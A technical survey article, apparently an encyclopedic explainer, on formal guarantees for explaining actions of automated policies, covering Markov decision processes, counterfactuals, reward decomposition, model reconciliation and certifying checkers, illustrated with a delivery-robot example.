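# Formal guarantees about why an automated policy took an action

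## What is being asked when someone asks why a policy took an action?

An automated policy is a rule that selects actions for a machine or a program, such as the route a delivery robot takes or the dose a treatment system recommends. Most such systems act repeatedly, observing the result of each action before choosing the next, and that result is rarely certain in advance. The people who operate these systems, or who bear the consequences, often want to know why the policy took a particular action. Researchers in automated planning, reinforcement learning (the training of policies from rewards), formal verification and causal inference have developed methods that answer with a guarantee, which is a precise claim about the decision that is proved, or bounded with a stated probability, under listed assumptions.

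Someone who asks why a policy took an action may want to be shown that the action was the best one available, that certain facts forced it, or only that the policy running was the one the operator had declared. These claims need different models and different evidence, and a proof of one is seldom a proof of another.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). The tutorial survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states $S$ with a starting state, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

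A policy, written $\pi$, maps the information available to the agent to the action it takes. In an MDP, the agent observes the state. In general, a policy can depend on the whole history and choose actions at random, but Suilen and colleagues note that for many objectives, at least one optimal policy is simply a function from states to actions.

The value $V_\pi(s)$ of a state is the total reward to expect from there on if the agent follows $\pi$. The action value adds one degree of freedom, because the agent may take any action now and only then return to the policy:

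$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_\pi(s') + R(s,a)$$

Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, put the same definition in words: the expected return from starting in the state, taking the action, "and thereafter following π". The word "thereafter" matters a good deal for explanation, since it makes the worth of a present action depend on future conduct. The formula has no discount factor, a number below 1 by which many applications shrink later rewards. The optimal value $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which puts the best action in place of the policy's own:

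$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big\}$$

### The delivery robot

An example illustrates the definitions. A robot carrying a parcel reaches a junction and has to pick a route. Rewards are not discounted, and every run ends after at most two decisions.

| State | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Long route | Delivers for certain | 6 |
| Junction | Short route | Delivers, with probability 0.9 | 10 |
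| | | Gets stuck, with probability 0.1 | Depends on the next action |
| Stuck | Call for help | The run ends | −20 |
| Stuck | Force its way | Succeeds, with probability 0.5 | +10 |
| | | Fails, with probability 0.5 | −100 |

Forcing its way brings $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$ on average. The action value of the short route is therefore

$$Q_\pi(\text{junction}, \text{short}) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times V_\pi(\text{stuck}) = 9 + 0.1 \times V_\pi(\text{stuck}).$$

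If the robot's policy is to call for help when stuck, $V_\pi(\text{stuck})$ is −20 and the short route is worth 7. If its policy is to force its way, $V_\pi(\text{stuck})$ is −45 and the short route is worth 4.5. The long route is worth 6 in either case. So the short route is better only for the robot that will call for help, although both robots face the same junction with the same probabilities. If a robot calls for help with probability $q$ and otherwise forces its way, the short route is worth $4.5 + 2.5q$, which exceeds 6 when $q$ is above 0.6.

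The optimal policy calls for help if stuck, because −20 is better than −45, and so it takes the short route. A robot that takes the short route but would force its way if stuck makes the same move at the junction. Given what this robot would do later, though, the move lowers its expected reward by 1.5. Any claim about an action's value has to name the policy that follows, because "It took the best route" is true of this robot only if we assume it will act optimally after the junction.

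### Why sequences are harder to explain than single decisions

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), an overview presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, makes a general case for the point that the robot example illustrates. It notes that much early work on explainable AI dealt with single-shot decisions, especially the outputs of neural-network classifiers. A common tool there is feature attribution, which scores how strongly each input influenced an output. Researchers can apply it to a policy network to learn which features of the current state influenced the action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle what may follow. For the robot, an attribution might single out the length of the two routes, but the comparison between 7 and 4.5 depends on the plan for getting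 unstuck, which is not an input feature.

The objective can also be harder to state. A classifier's explanation usually has one fixed purpose, to show which features counted, whereas a sequential agent may have a goal state to reach, a reward to accumulate or a requirement on the whole course of events. A plan that runs to hundreds or thousands of steps is also hard to communicate. People readily attribute agency to systems that act over time, so they may expect an explanation in terms of intent and belief, which a table of action values does not provide.

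A further difficulty is that an agent may not carry out the plan behind its decision. Baier and colleagues point out that events may occur that the agent's model did not include, and that the agent may change its plan midway. Suppose the robot takes the short route, planning to call for help if it gets stuck, but when it does get stuck it replans and forces its way through. Its justification at the junction rested on a plan it later dropped. Whether the original explanation was wrong, or was right when given and later became outdated, depends on whether it made a claim about the robot's future behaviour.

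The overview separates three things that an explanation can be about: the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the algorithm that made the decisions, and the environment, including any mismatch between the agent's model and reality. It was written by organisers of a September 2024 seminar on the subject at Schloss Dagstuhl. The seminar's report, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues), records a proposal to place explanations along two axes: the number of states they involve and the stretch of time they cover. The question "Why the short route here?" is local on both axes, but an answer that mentions the call for help covers a longer stretch of time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise gives sequence-level methods their own category. These include methods that compare what the agent did with the sequence an alternative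 policy would produce, and methods that identify which elements of a sequence mattered most for the objective.

### Hidden states, uncertain probabilities and causes

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state and that the transition probabilities are exact. It also does not determine what would have happened in a particular past case. Three extensions address these limits.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the agent receives observations that bear on the state without revealing it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to the problem of choosing optimal actions in this setting. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state. After it takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, the new belief follows from a formula that *Partially Observable Reference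 Policy Programming* (2025) gives in essentially this form:

$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} P(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state, given the old belief and the action. Multiplying it by $Z$, the probability of the observation in that state, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the new belief. Policies and action values are now functions of the belief instead of the state.

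Suppose, in a variant of the example, that the short route is already either clear (with probability 0.9) or blocked when the robot arrives, and that the robot has a camera that is right eight times in ten. A reading of "blocked" lowers the robot's belief that the route is clear to $0.18/0.26$, or about 0.69. For a robot that calls for help, the short route is then worth only about 0.8, so it should take the long route. Sometimes it will do so when the short route is clear. The choice is still correct given the robot's belief, but an explanation that cites only the true state of the road will make it look like an error.

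An interval MDP keeps the state visible but gives each transition probability only a lower and an upper bound. Suilen and colleagues treat the unknown probabilities as the choice of an adversary, "nature", who picks the worst distribution that the bounds allow:

$$\underline{V}(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a) + \inf_{P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\underline{V}(s')\Big\}$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest value over all admissible distributions. If the chance of delivering by the short route is between 0.85 and 0.95, that route is worth between 5.5 and 8.5 for a robot that calls for help. (To fit the formula, the reward of 10 must attach to arrival rather than to the action, because the expected reward depends on the unknown probability.) The worst case of 5.5 is below the long route's 6, so a robot that maximizes its worst-case value takes the long route, while one that uses the point estimate of 0.9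 takes the short route.

Neither model says what would have happened on a given day had the robot chosen otherwise. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes the point directly: an MDP helps to predict future states and to design policies, but a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in this same case had something been different, requires a structural causal model. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives such a model four parts, $\langle \mathbf{U}, \mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F}, P(\mathbf{U})\rangle$. $\mathbf{V}$ holds the observed variables and $\mathbf{U}$ the unobserved ones, which factors outside the model determine. $\mathcal{F}$ contains one equation per observed variable, fixing it from its causes, and $P(\mathbf{U})$ is a probability distribution over the unobserved inputs. Lally, Kazemi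 and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write an MDP in this form as

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = \pi(S_t).$$

All the randomness now comes from $U_t$. At the junction, $U_t$ can be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and delivery by the short route succeeds whenever $U_t \le 0.9$.

To evaluate a counterfactual, one first infers which values of $U_t$ fit what happened, then sets the action to the alternative and runs the equations again with those values. If the robot took the short route and got stuck, the draw was above 0.9. The long route delivers whatever the draw, so it would have delivered that day. But when both the action taken and its alternative have uncertain outcomes, the transition probabilities do not determine how the outcome of one relates to the outcome of the other. Many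 structural causal models then fit the same MDP and, as Lally and colleagues stress, can give different counterfactual answers.

### Six claims that "why" can stand for

Questions about reasons usually imply an alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's remark that every why-question has an implicit "rather than", and gives the example of asking why a vehicle took road A rather than some other route. Making the contrast explicit narrows the question, but "why the short route rather than the long one?" can still be a request for at least six different kinds of answer.

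One question is whether the action was optimal, meaning that no available action has a higher action value, given a stated policy afterwards. For the robot that calls for help, answering this means comparing the action values 7 and 6. The resulting claim is about the model and the reward, not about how the robot chose, which could have been by coin toss.

Another person might ask which facts forced the choice. The answer is a sufficient explanation, meaning a set of facts that, under the stated assumptions, is enough to establish the claim made about the action. Suppose the robot's policy also receives the weather and the weight of the parcel. If it selects the short route whenever the map marks that route as open, regardless of the other inputs, then the map entry alone is a sufficient explanation of its choice. Such an explanation does not show that the policy is good.

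Causes are similar to forcing facts, but the two are not always the same. Roughly, a fact is a cause of an action if changing the fact would have changed the action. If calling for help cost more than 30, the short route would be worth less than 6 and a robot that compares action values would go the long way, so the cost of help is one cause of its choice. But suppose that a curfew and a low battery each rule out the long route. Either is enough to force the short one, so removing only one of them changes nothing. Definitions of causation have to say how to treat such cases. What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the modeller admits as possible causes. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) applies structural causal models to variables internal to the agent's own reasoning, holds the remaining variables fixed as context, and calls the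 division between them a design choice.

After a bad result, someone who asks "why did it do that?" often means that another action would have gone better. This is a counterfactual claim about one case, and it can be true even when the action was optimal. For example, a robot that took the short route, got stuck and called for help ended with a reward of −20, when the long route would have brought 6. The short route still had the highest expected reward. A proof that the action was optimal therefore does not answer a question about the 26 lost by not taking the long route, and that loss does not show that the policy was at fault.

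Intention concerns what the action was for. The robot's designers can foresee that it will get stuck one time in ten, but the robot is not trying to get stuck. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) explains the actions of agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. It does so using three kinds of factor, which are desires (the goal the action served), beliefs (conditions that held or failed to hold) and "valuings" (the agent's preference for one option over another). These factors can be read from such an agent's goal tree. No one has written them down for a trained neural network, so a claim about its intention needs a definition that applies to behaviour or to internal computation.

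The remaining question is whether the declared policy produced this action at all. A remote operator may have taken over, or the robot may have been running last month's software. Some algorithms also add randomness. Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates action values by simulating many random futures, may recommend different actions from the same inputs under different random seeds, as the Dagstuhl report notes. A proof that the declared policy would choose the short route doesn't explain the action of a robot that another program was steering. The paper on BDI agents makes a related assumption explicit by requiring the action in question to appear in the recorded sequence, since otherwise the right answer to "why did you do X?" is that the agent didn't do X.

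Surveys of the field usually divide it differently. *BXRL* (2026) pools the taxonomies of three earlier surveys of explainable reinforcement learning into five targets of explanation, including a single action, the whole policy and the objective. The target specifies what an explanation is about, but not what kind of claim it is. An explanation of a single action may be a claim that the action was optimal or a claim about what caused it, so two methods with the same target may support largely unrelated conclusions.

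### What makes an explanation checkable

A guarantee about an action has four parts: a claim, a model in which the claim is true or false, evidence for the claim, and a checker, which is the program or person that tests the evidence. "The robot took the short route because it was best" is an incomplete claim. The complete claim is that if the robot calls for help when stuck, no action at the junction has a higher action value than the short route. The model is the MDP in the table above, without discounting. The evidence is the values −20 for being stuck and 7 for the short route, and the checker is anyone who can put these numbers into the formula and compare the result with 6. For larger problems, the evidence can be a certificate, which is data that lets a simple, separate program confirm the claim without repeating the computation that produced it.

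Naming the model matters because the proof applies only to that model. If deliveries by the short route succeed only eight times in ten in the actual city, that route is worth 4 and the long route is better, even though the proof remains valid. Any difference between the model and the world is called model misspecification.

Research on explanation often measures the effect on the person who receives it. In the Dagstuhl report, participants from automated planning list four dimensions for judging an explanation: understanding, trust, satisfaction and formal guarantees. The last includes soundness (consistency with the underlying planning system), completeness, verification, theoretical bounds and coverage of the relevant parts of the decision. They add that the dimensions interact, since formal guarantees can build trust. But people may trust an explanation that lacks such guarantees. A study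 by Claudia Goldman, presented at the seminar, tested automated notifications about a driving system's behaviour on more than 800 online participants and found that the notifications can raise understanding and trust. Samer Nashed reported user studies in which people preferred some types of explanation to others. Such results are useful for design, but a fluent and false explanation could also score well on trust and preference. One working group, which included cognitive scientists, warned that people can similarly justify a choice well when asked, even though the justification may not match the choice.

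An explanation can also be checkable without being persuasive. A list of action values for ten million states may prove beyond doubt that a policy is optimal without helping any reader understand it. But if a checkable explanation is wrong, someone can find the error. If the robot's operator says that it chose the short route because that route is quicker and customers like quick delivery, there is little to test. If the operator says that the short route was worth 7 because the robot calls for help when stuck, an inspector can look at what the policy does in the stuck state. If the policy makes the robot force its way through instead, the route is worth only 4.5 and the explanation is wrong.

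## Was the action the best one available, and which outcomes make it so?

Comparing the action values 7 and 6 is enough to prove that the short route is best for a robot that calls for help when stuck, but it doesn't show which outcomes give the short route its value. In a model with millions of states, an action value sums over a vast number of possible futures, and a reader will want to know which of them make the action best.

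### Minimal sufficient explanations

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, rewrite the value of an action as a sum over outcomes and then look for the few that prove it optimal. They start from the occupancy frequency of a state, which is the expected number of times the agent will visit it. For an agent that starts in $s_0$ and follows $\pi$, the frequencies satisfy

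$$\lambda_\pi(s') = \delta(s',s_0) + \gamma\sum_{s} P(s,\pi(s),s')\,\lambda_\pi(s)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later visits count for less. A frequency is not a probability, and it can exceed 1 if the agent returns to a state. The value of the policy is the sum of each frequency times the reward collected there:

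$$V_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda_\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$$

The same sum gives an action value if the agent takes the action in question first and follows the optimal policy afterwards.

One term for every state would still be far too many. The method applies to factored MDPs, in which a state is a combination of variables, such as the courses a student has completed and the current term. Khan and colleagues pool all the states that yield the same reward, which leaves one term $\lambda_i r_i$ for each reward value. An explanation $E$ is a selection of these terms. It credits every omitted term with the lowest reward in the model, $r_{\min}$:

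$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_{\min}$$

The explanation is sufficient if $V_E$ exceeds the value of every other action. Since $V_E$ never exceeds the true value of the chosen action, passing this test proves that the action is optimal. If two actions tie for the best value, even the full list of terms fails the test, because the inequality is strict.

A minimal explanation uses as few terms as possible. In *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a later account of the method, Khan, Poupart and Black define the gain from including a term as $\lambda_i(r_i - r_{\min})$, the amount by which $V_E$ rises when that term moves from the omitted group to the selected one. The algorithm adds terms from largest gain to smallest until $V_E$ exceeds the value of the second-best action. Because gains add up, no other selection of the same size gives a higher $V_E$,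 so the algorithm stops at the smallest sufficient number of terms. Sorting by the size of the terms themselves could give a longer list. For example, a term with a reward of zero adds nothing to the value, but including it may rule out a heavy loss.

For the robot, counting only final outcomes is simplest. Each run ends in exactly one of them, so their frequencies are ordinary probabilities.

| Outcome of the short route | Frequency | Reward | Term | Gain if the worst reward is −100 | Gain if the worst reward is −20 |
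|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 99 | 27 |
| Gets stuck, calls for help | 0.1 | −20 | −2 | 8 | 0 |

The lowest reward in the model is −100, for a failed attempt to force a way through. "Delivers" comes first because it has the larger gain, but by itself it gives $9 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -1$, which is below the long route's 6. Adding the second outcome brings the total to 7, so the explanation needs both. If the robot could not force its way through, the worst reward would be −20, and "delivers" alone would give $9 - 2 = 7$. The policy never uses this option, but including it in the model doubles the explanation from one outcome to two. The worst-case rule makes the explanation longer, but the reader doesn't need to know the rewards of the omitted outcomes.

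Khan and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the explanation. Neither operation affects which policy is optimal. If the explanation changes after a designer edits the model, the edit must therefore have done more than shift or rescale the rewards.

### How many terms the explanations needed

Khan and colleagues first tested their explanations on a model that advises University of Waterloo students on which pair of elective courses to take each term. A student has three terms to pass six electives and cover three subject areas. The transition probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The model has 117.4 million states, but its two reward variables take only two values each, so an explanation can contain at most four terms. The explanation needed one term in 134 of the starting states they tried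 and two in the other 48.

The second was a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, with explanations meant for the caregiver. An explanation could have up to 19 terms, but across 382 random starting states, every explanation needed between two and six, and 355 needed no more than four. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the course-advising model, the second-best action's value averaged 46% of the best action's when the explanation needed one term and 81% when it needed two.

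Once the optimal policy and the second-best action had been computed, the program took about one second per explanation for the courses and four for handwashing, on a laptop of the time. The slow step is finding the frequencies, which in the worst case takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. The program kept this manageable by treating states with identical values as one. For a restricted class of deterministic MDPs with only positive rewards, *Explainable Deterministic MDPs* (Bertram and Wei, 2018) shows how to work out which rewards the optimal policy will collect, and whether once or repeatedly, without first computing that policy.

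Khan and colleagues also showed 37 computer science students five recommendations each, three with explanations written by their program and two with explanations written by human advisers. Students understood the program's explanation without further information in 59% of the 111 responses, believed it was accurate in 76%, and reported learning something that helped with the decision in 71%. They at first disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases and changed their minds in 9 of these. Most of the remaining disagreements involved things the model lacked, such as the student's interests or career plans. When asked which explanation was most convincing, 57% of the students wanted both kinds together, 32% chose the adviser's alone, and 11% chose the program's alone.

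These are reports of what students understood and believed. Every recommendation the program explained was optimal in its model, so the study could not show whether the explanations help people notice bad advice. In the 9 cases where a student changed their mind, they moved towards the model's answer, which was right for that student only if the model included what they cared about.

### What the reader still has to take on trust

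One of the sample explanations is a single statement that taking two particular courses is likely to lead to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". A proof that the action is optimal supports this statement, but to repeat the proof a reader would also need the reward for completing the courses, the lowest reward in the model and the values of the 20 other pairs of courses. Some students in the study asked for the frequencies under other actions. Many also wanted to know why one action was better than a specific alternative, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to print the same terms for the action the student preferred.

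At the junction, the reader has to trust that the long route is worth 6. Suppose it were really worth 8 and the program had wrongly computed 5. The explanation for choosing the short route would still pass its test, since 7 is more than 5, but its conclusion that the short route is better would be false. Ruling this out requires a separate check on the values of the rejected actions.

The reader also has to accept the model. Khan and colleagues acknowledge in their later account that the method cannot justify the transition probabilities or the rewards, because it takes them as given. They see this as a reason to show the explanations to experts, who already accept the theory of maximizing expected reward and mainly need to inspect the inputs.

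### Splitting the reward into types

An outcome's frequency and reward show that it matters, but the reward may combine several concerns. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) write the reward as a sum of meaningful types, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$, so the action value splits in the same way, $Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_{\pi,c}(s,a)$. They explain why the agent prefers one action to another by listing the difference between the two actions' values for each type.

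The robot's rewards could be the customer's payment minus any costs. The customer pays 10 for a delivery, the extra time on the long route costs 4, and help costs 20. Damage from a failed attempt to force a way through would cost 100, but the expected cost of damage is zero if the robot calls for help.

| Type of reward | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for delivery | 9 | 10 | −1 |
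| Travel time | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Cost of help | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | +1 |

With many types, even this list can overwhelm a reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a shorter version. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the total of all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 3 and travel time is an advantage of 4, so it forms the positive part by itself. The negative part shows why each advantage in the positive part is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh the positive part without its smallest member. Removing travel time leaves nothing on the positive side, so any single disadvantage is enough, and the rule for ties picks the larger one, the cost of help. The explanation is then that the short route saves enough time to be worth the risk of having to pay for help.

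Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the shorter version as a certificate for the preference. They note that the method of Khan and colleagues is stricter and produces longer explanations, because it assumes the worst case for everything it leaves out. Their own method uses the values that the agent predicts. This makes the explanations shorter, but readers have to trust more of those predictions, since an error in an omitted disadvantage can reverse the conclusion. Each explanation also compares only two actions, so showing that an action is the best of the 21 in the course-advising model would take 20 explanations.

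The result also depends on how the designer divides the reward. If travel time and help both counted as "operating costs", the short route would have an advantage of 2 under that heading and a disadvantage of 1 in payments. The values would still add up correctly, but the explanation would no longer show the risk of getting stuck and paying for help. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to divide the reward, giving it the reward function's code and a description of the system. A program can test whether the resulting components sum to the original reward, but someone has to judge whether they make the distinctions a reader needs.

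### Learning values that describe the policy

An agent that learns from experience has to estimate the component values, and some ways of doing so give misleading explanations. One earlier algorithm, the hybrid reward architecture, updates each component as if the agent would always act to maximize that component. For a stuck robot, it values the payment component at 5 and the help component at 0, as if the robot will force its way, but values the damage component at 0, as if the robot will call for help. These add up to +5, although the best that any single policy can achieve is −20. Another algorithm, drSARSA, learns the values of the policy that the agent follows during training, which includes random exploration. If the robot still forced its way one time in twenty while learning, the short route would be valued at 6.875.

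Juozapaitis and colleagues use an update, which they call drQ, that first finds the next action $a^+$ with the highest total value and then moves every component towards the value of that same action:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\big], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Each component provably converges with probability 1 to its true value under the optimal policy, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink in the usual way. The proof covers values stored in a table, but not the neural-network version used for larger problems.

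Researchers computed the correct component values for a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, and compared them with the learned values. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA came close to the correct values, but the hybrid architecture did not. Its agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The component values showed that it did this because the value for gold included gold the agent would collect on a later detour, which it never made.

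The decomposition exposed other faults in Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing. The agents that landed successfully responded almost entirely to shaping rewards (extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning) and hardly at all to the penalty for crashing. In the hybrid architecture, some components that could only be penalties had large positive values, an error that Juozapaitis and colleagues traced to the optimizer. These case studies were written for specialists debugging agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists several later works that combine the component values with other kinds of explanation.

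### Actions taken to gain information

Some actions bring no reward and make sense only because of what the agent will learn. In the variant of the example where the short route is clear with probability 0.9, suppose the robot can choose whether to stop and use its camera, which is right eight times in ten. Without the camera it takes the short route and expects 7. With the camera it takes the long route after a reading of "blocked" and the short route after a reading of "clear", and expects

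$$0.26 \times 6 + 0.72 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 20 = 8.36$$

Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 1.36. An explanation in terms of rewards would show this penalty, and perhaps fewer calls for help later, but not that the benefit comes from a better-informed choice. Khan and colleagues noted in their later account that it was not obvious how to extend their method to partially observable problems, where the states the agent visits can't be identified.

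Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information*, propose a method called Sequential Information Probing. It compares the agent's original POMDP with a "mirror" version in which the agent sees a chosen set of features $F$ perfectly for the next $K$ steps. The value of information is the expected gain,

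$$\text{VoI}(b,F,K) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[V_{F,s}(b,K) - V(b)\big]$$

where $b$ is the agent's belief and $V_{F,s}$ is the value when the true state is $s$ and the agent can see $F$. The expectation runs over the agent's own belief, because the true state is unknown. A robot that knew the state of the short route would take it when clear and avoid it when blocked, for an expected $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$. The value of information is 2.6, so no camera, however good, could justify a stop that costs more than that.

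When several features are hidden, the value of learning one may depend on whether the agent also knows another. Mahmud and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the total value among the features. It averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the agent could learn them. The shares add up exactly to the value of knowing all the hidden features. The method needs a solution for every subset of features, so each additional feature doubles the number of problems to solve, but the program can solve them in advance.

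A second measure, the influence of information, applies to past behaviour. It compares how likely the observed actions were under the agent's actual policy with how likely they would have been if the agent had known the hidden features. If the robot would not have stopped had it known the state of the road, it stopped to get information. If it would have stopped anyway, perhaps to let a pedestrian pass, the measure is near zero.

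The mirror model has three variants. In the first, the agent is guaranteed to see the features for exactly $K$ steps. In the second, it may lose sight of them with a fixed probability at each step. In the third, it receives the information but does not adapt its policy. Mahmud and colleagues tested all three on four small models of a self-driving car, with 12 to 36 states. The most important feature sometimes differed between variants. For the car's encounter with a pedestrian, the rank correlation between the first variant and the third was only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The rankings differ because some behaviour is sensible only with a guarantee. At a crossing, the car will make two moves in a row, into the intersection and straight on, only if it is guaranteed to know the state of one of the lanes for at least two steps. A claim about the value of information therefore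 has to specify the variant.

For problems too large to solve exactly, a neural network estimates the values. In tests, the network chose the same action as the original policy in about 91% to 99% of cases, so an explanation based on it may occasionally describe a different policy. Mahmud and colleagues also installed the method in a real test vehicle. The developers' display shows a question mark over each feature, which becomes more opaque as the value of information rises. When a traffic light turned green and the car did not move, a bright question mark over the light showed that the car's estimate of the signal was still uncertain. They left user studies for later work.

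### When the listener has a different model

A listener can understand an explanation and still disagree with it because they have a different idea of the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that an explanation based only on the agent's own model is a soliloquy. They propose that the agent instead suggest changes to the listener's model that make its plan optimal there too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) formally defines a problem that starts with a plan that is optimal in the robot's model but perhaps not in the human's. A solution is an update to the human's model after which the plan is optimal in both.

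*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) adapts this to MDPs. The robot's and listener's models share their states and actions but may differ in transition probabilities, rewards, discounting and where a run starts. An explanation is a set of these parameters for which the listener adopts the robot's values. It is complete if the robot's policy is then optimal in the listener's model, and minimal if no other complete explanation takes less effort to communicate.

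Suppose a new employee believes that the short route leaves the robot stuck three times in ten and that the penalty for needing help is only 5. In the employee's model, the short route is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 5 = 5.5$, so the robot should take the long route. Telling the employee that the real risk is one in ten raises this value to 8.5, and the employee now agrees that the robot should take the short route. This single fact is a minimal explanation. But the employee still believes that the penalty is 5 instead of 20, and so agrees partly for a mistaken reason.

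Finding the smallest update can be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that, in the basic planning setting, the decision version of the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a complexity class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Roughly, the search has to find an update and also show that no better plan exists in the resulting model.

The approach also makes strong assumptions. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists two of them, that the agent's model is correct and that the agent has an approximation of the human's model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the "mental model" in these methods is only the version of the problem that the agent believes the user has in mind. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability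 and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) says it is unrealistic to assume the mental model is known when robots assist people at home or in care. It uses a language model to predict from the user's question where the user's model differs from the robot's.

Sreedharan and colleagues learn which statements make an action seem reasonable, without explicitly modelling the listener. They showed 45 online workers a warehouse robot that carried a fragile box and made a detour to an inspection station. The workers marked which moves they found inexplicable, before and after reading short messages about the task. The researchers excluded seven workers who found nothing odd in the first run. A decision tree trained on the remaining 38 predicted the workers' judgements with a cross-validated score of 0.935. It also predicted that the single message that fragile boxes need inspection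 would be enough to explain the detour, since people would infer that this box was fragile.

The decision tree predicts whether people will accept a message, which does not depend on whether the message is true. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and note the "troubling similarities" between generating useful explanations and generating lies. The employee at the junction would also have accepted the short route after being falsely told that the long one brings in only 5, because 5.5 is more than 5. The employee could not have detected the falsehood from their own model.

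## How can someone check the claim without trusting the software that made it?

An explanation of the short route can pass its own test even when the program has undervalued the long route. Running the program again wouldn't reveal the error, because a bug would produce the same wrong number twice. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with evidence that a small, separate checker can test. If the evidence passes, the answer is right, however the program found it. Similarly, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying its factors, 83 and 97, without knowing how to find them.

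### A certificate for the delivery robot

For the robot, the certificate is two numbers, 7 for the junction and −20 for the stuck state. For each action in each state, the checker tests one inequality that compares the state's number with the value of taking that action.

| State | Action | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | Long route | 7 ≥ 6 |
| Junction | Short route | 7 ≥ 9 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 |
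| Stuck | Call for help | −20 ≥ −20 |
| Stuck | Force its way | −20 ≥ −45 |

The tests for the stuck state show that the robot can't get more than −20 on average from there, whatever it does. Given that, the tests for the junction show that no policy can get more than 7 from there, even one that chooses at random, because an average of numbers that are at most 7 is also at most 7. The tests for the short route and for calling for help hold with equality, so a policy that takes these two actions gets exactly 7 and is therefore optimal.

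Suppose the solver had wrongly given the stuck state a value of −30. The test for calling for help would fail, because −30 ≥ −20 is false. If the solver had given −10 for the stuck state and 8 for the junction, all four inequalities would hold, because 8 is a true but loose upper limit. But no action in the stuck state is worth −10, so the checker could not confirm that any policy reaches the limit. If the solver had undervalued the long route, and that route were really worth 8, the checker would calculate its value from the model and find that 7 ≥ 8 is false.

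The checker does a line of arithmetic for each action and doesn't have to search for the best policy. It needs the MDP and assumes that the MDP's probabilities and rewards are correct. It also can't verify that the robot is running the certified policy; cryptographic proofs address that problem.

### Fixed point certificates

Probabilistic model checkers, the programs that compute such values for large MDPs, are complex enough to need checking themselves. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four sources of error: ordinary bugs, algorithms whose designers don't know they are unsound, rounding in floating-point arithmetic, and faults in third-party libraries. They propose certificates that work for every finite MDP and cover two quantities, the probability of ever reaching a set of target states and the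 expected reward collected on the way there.

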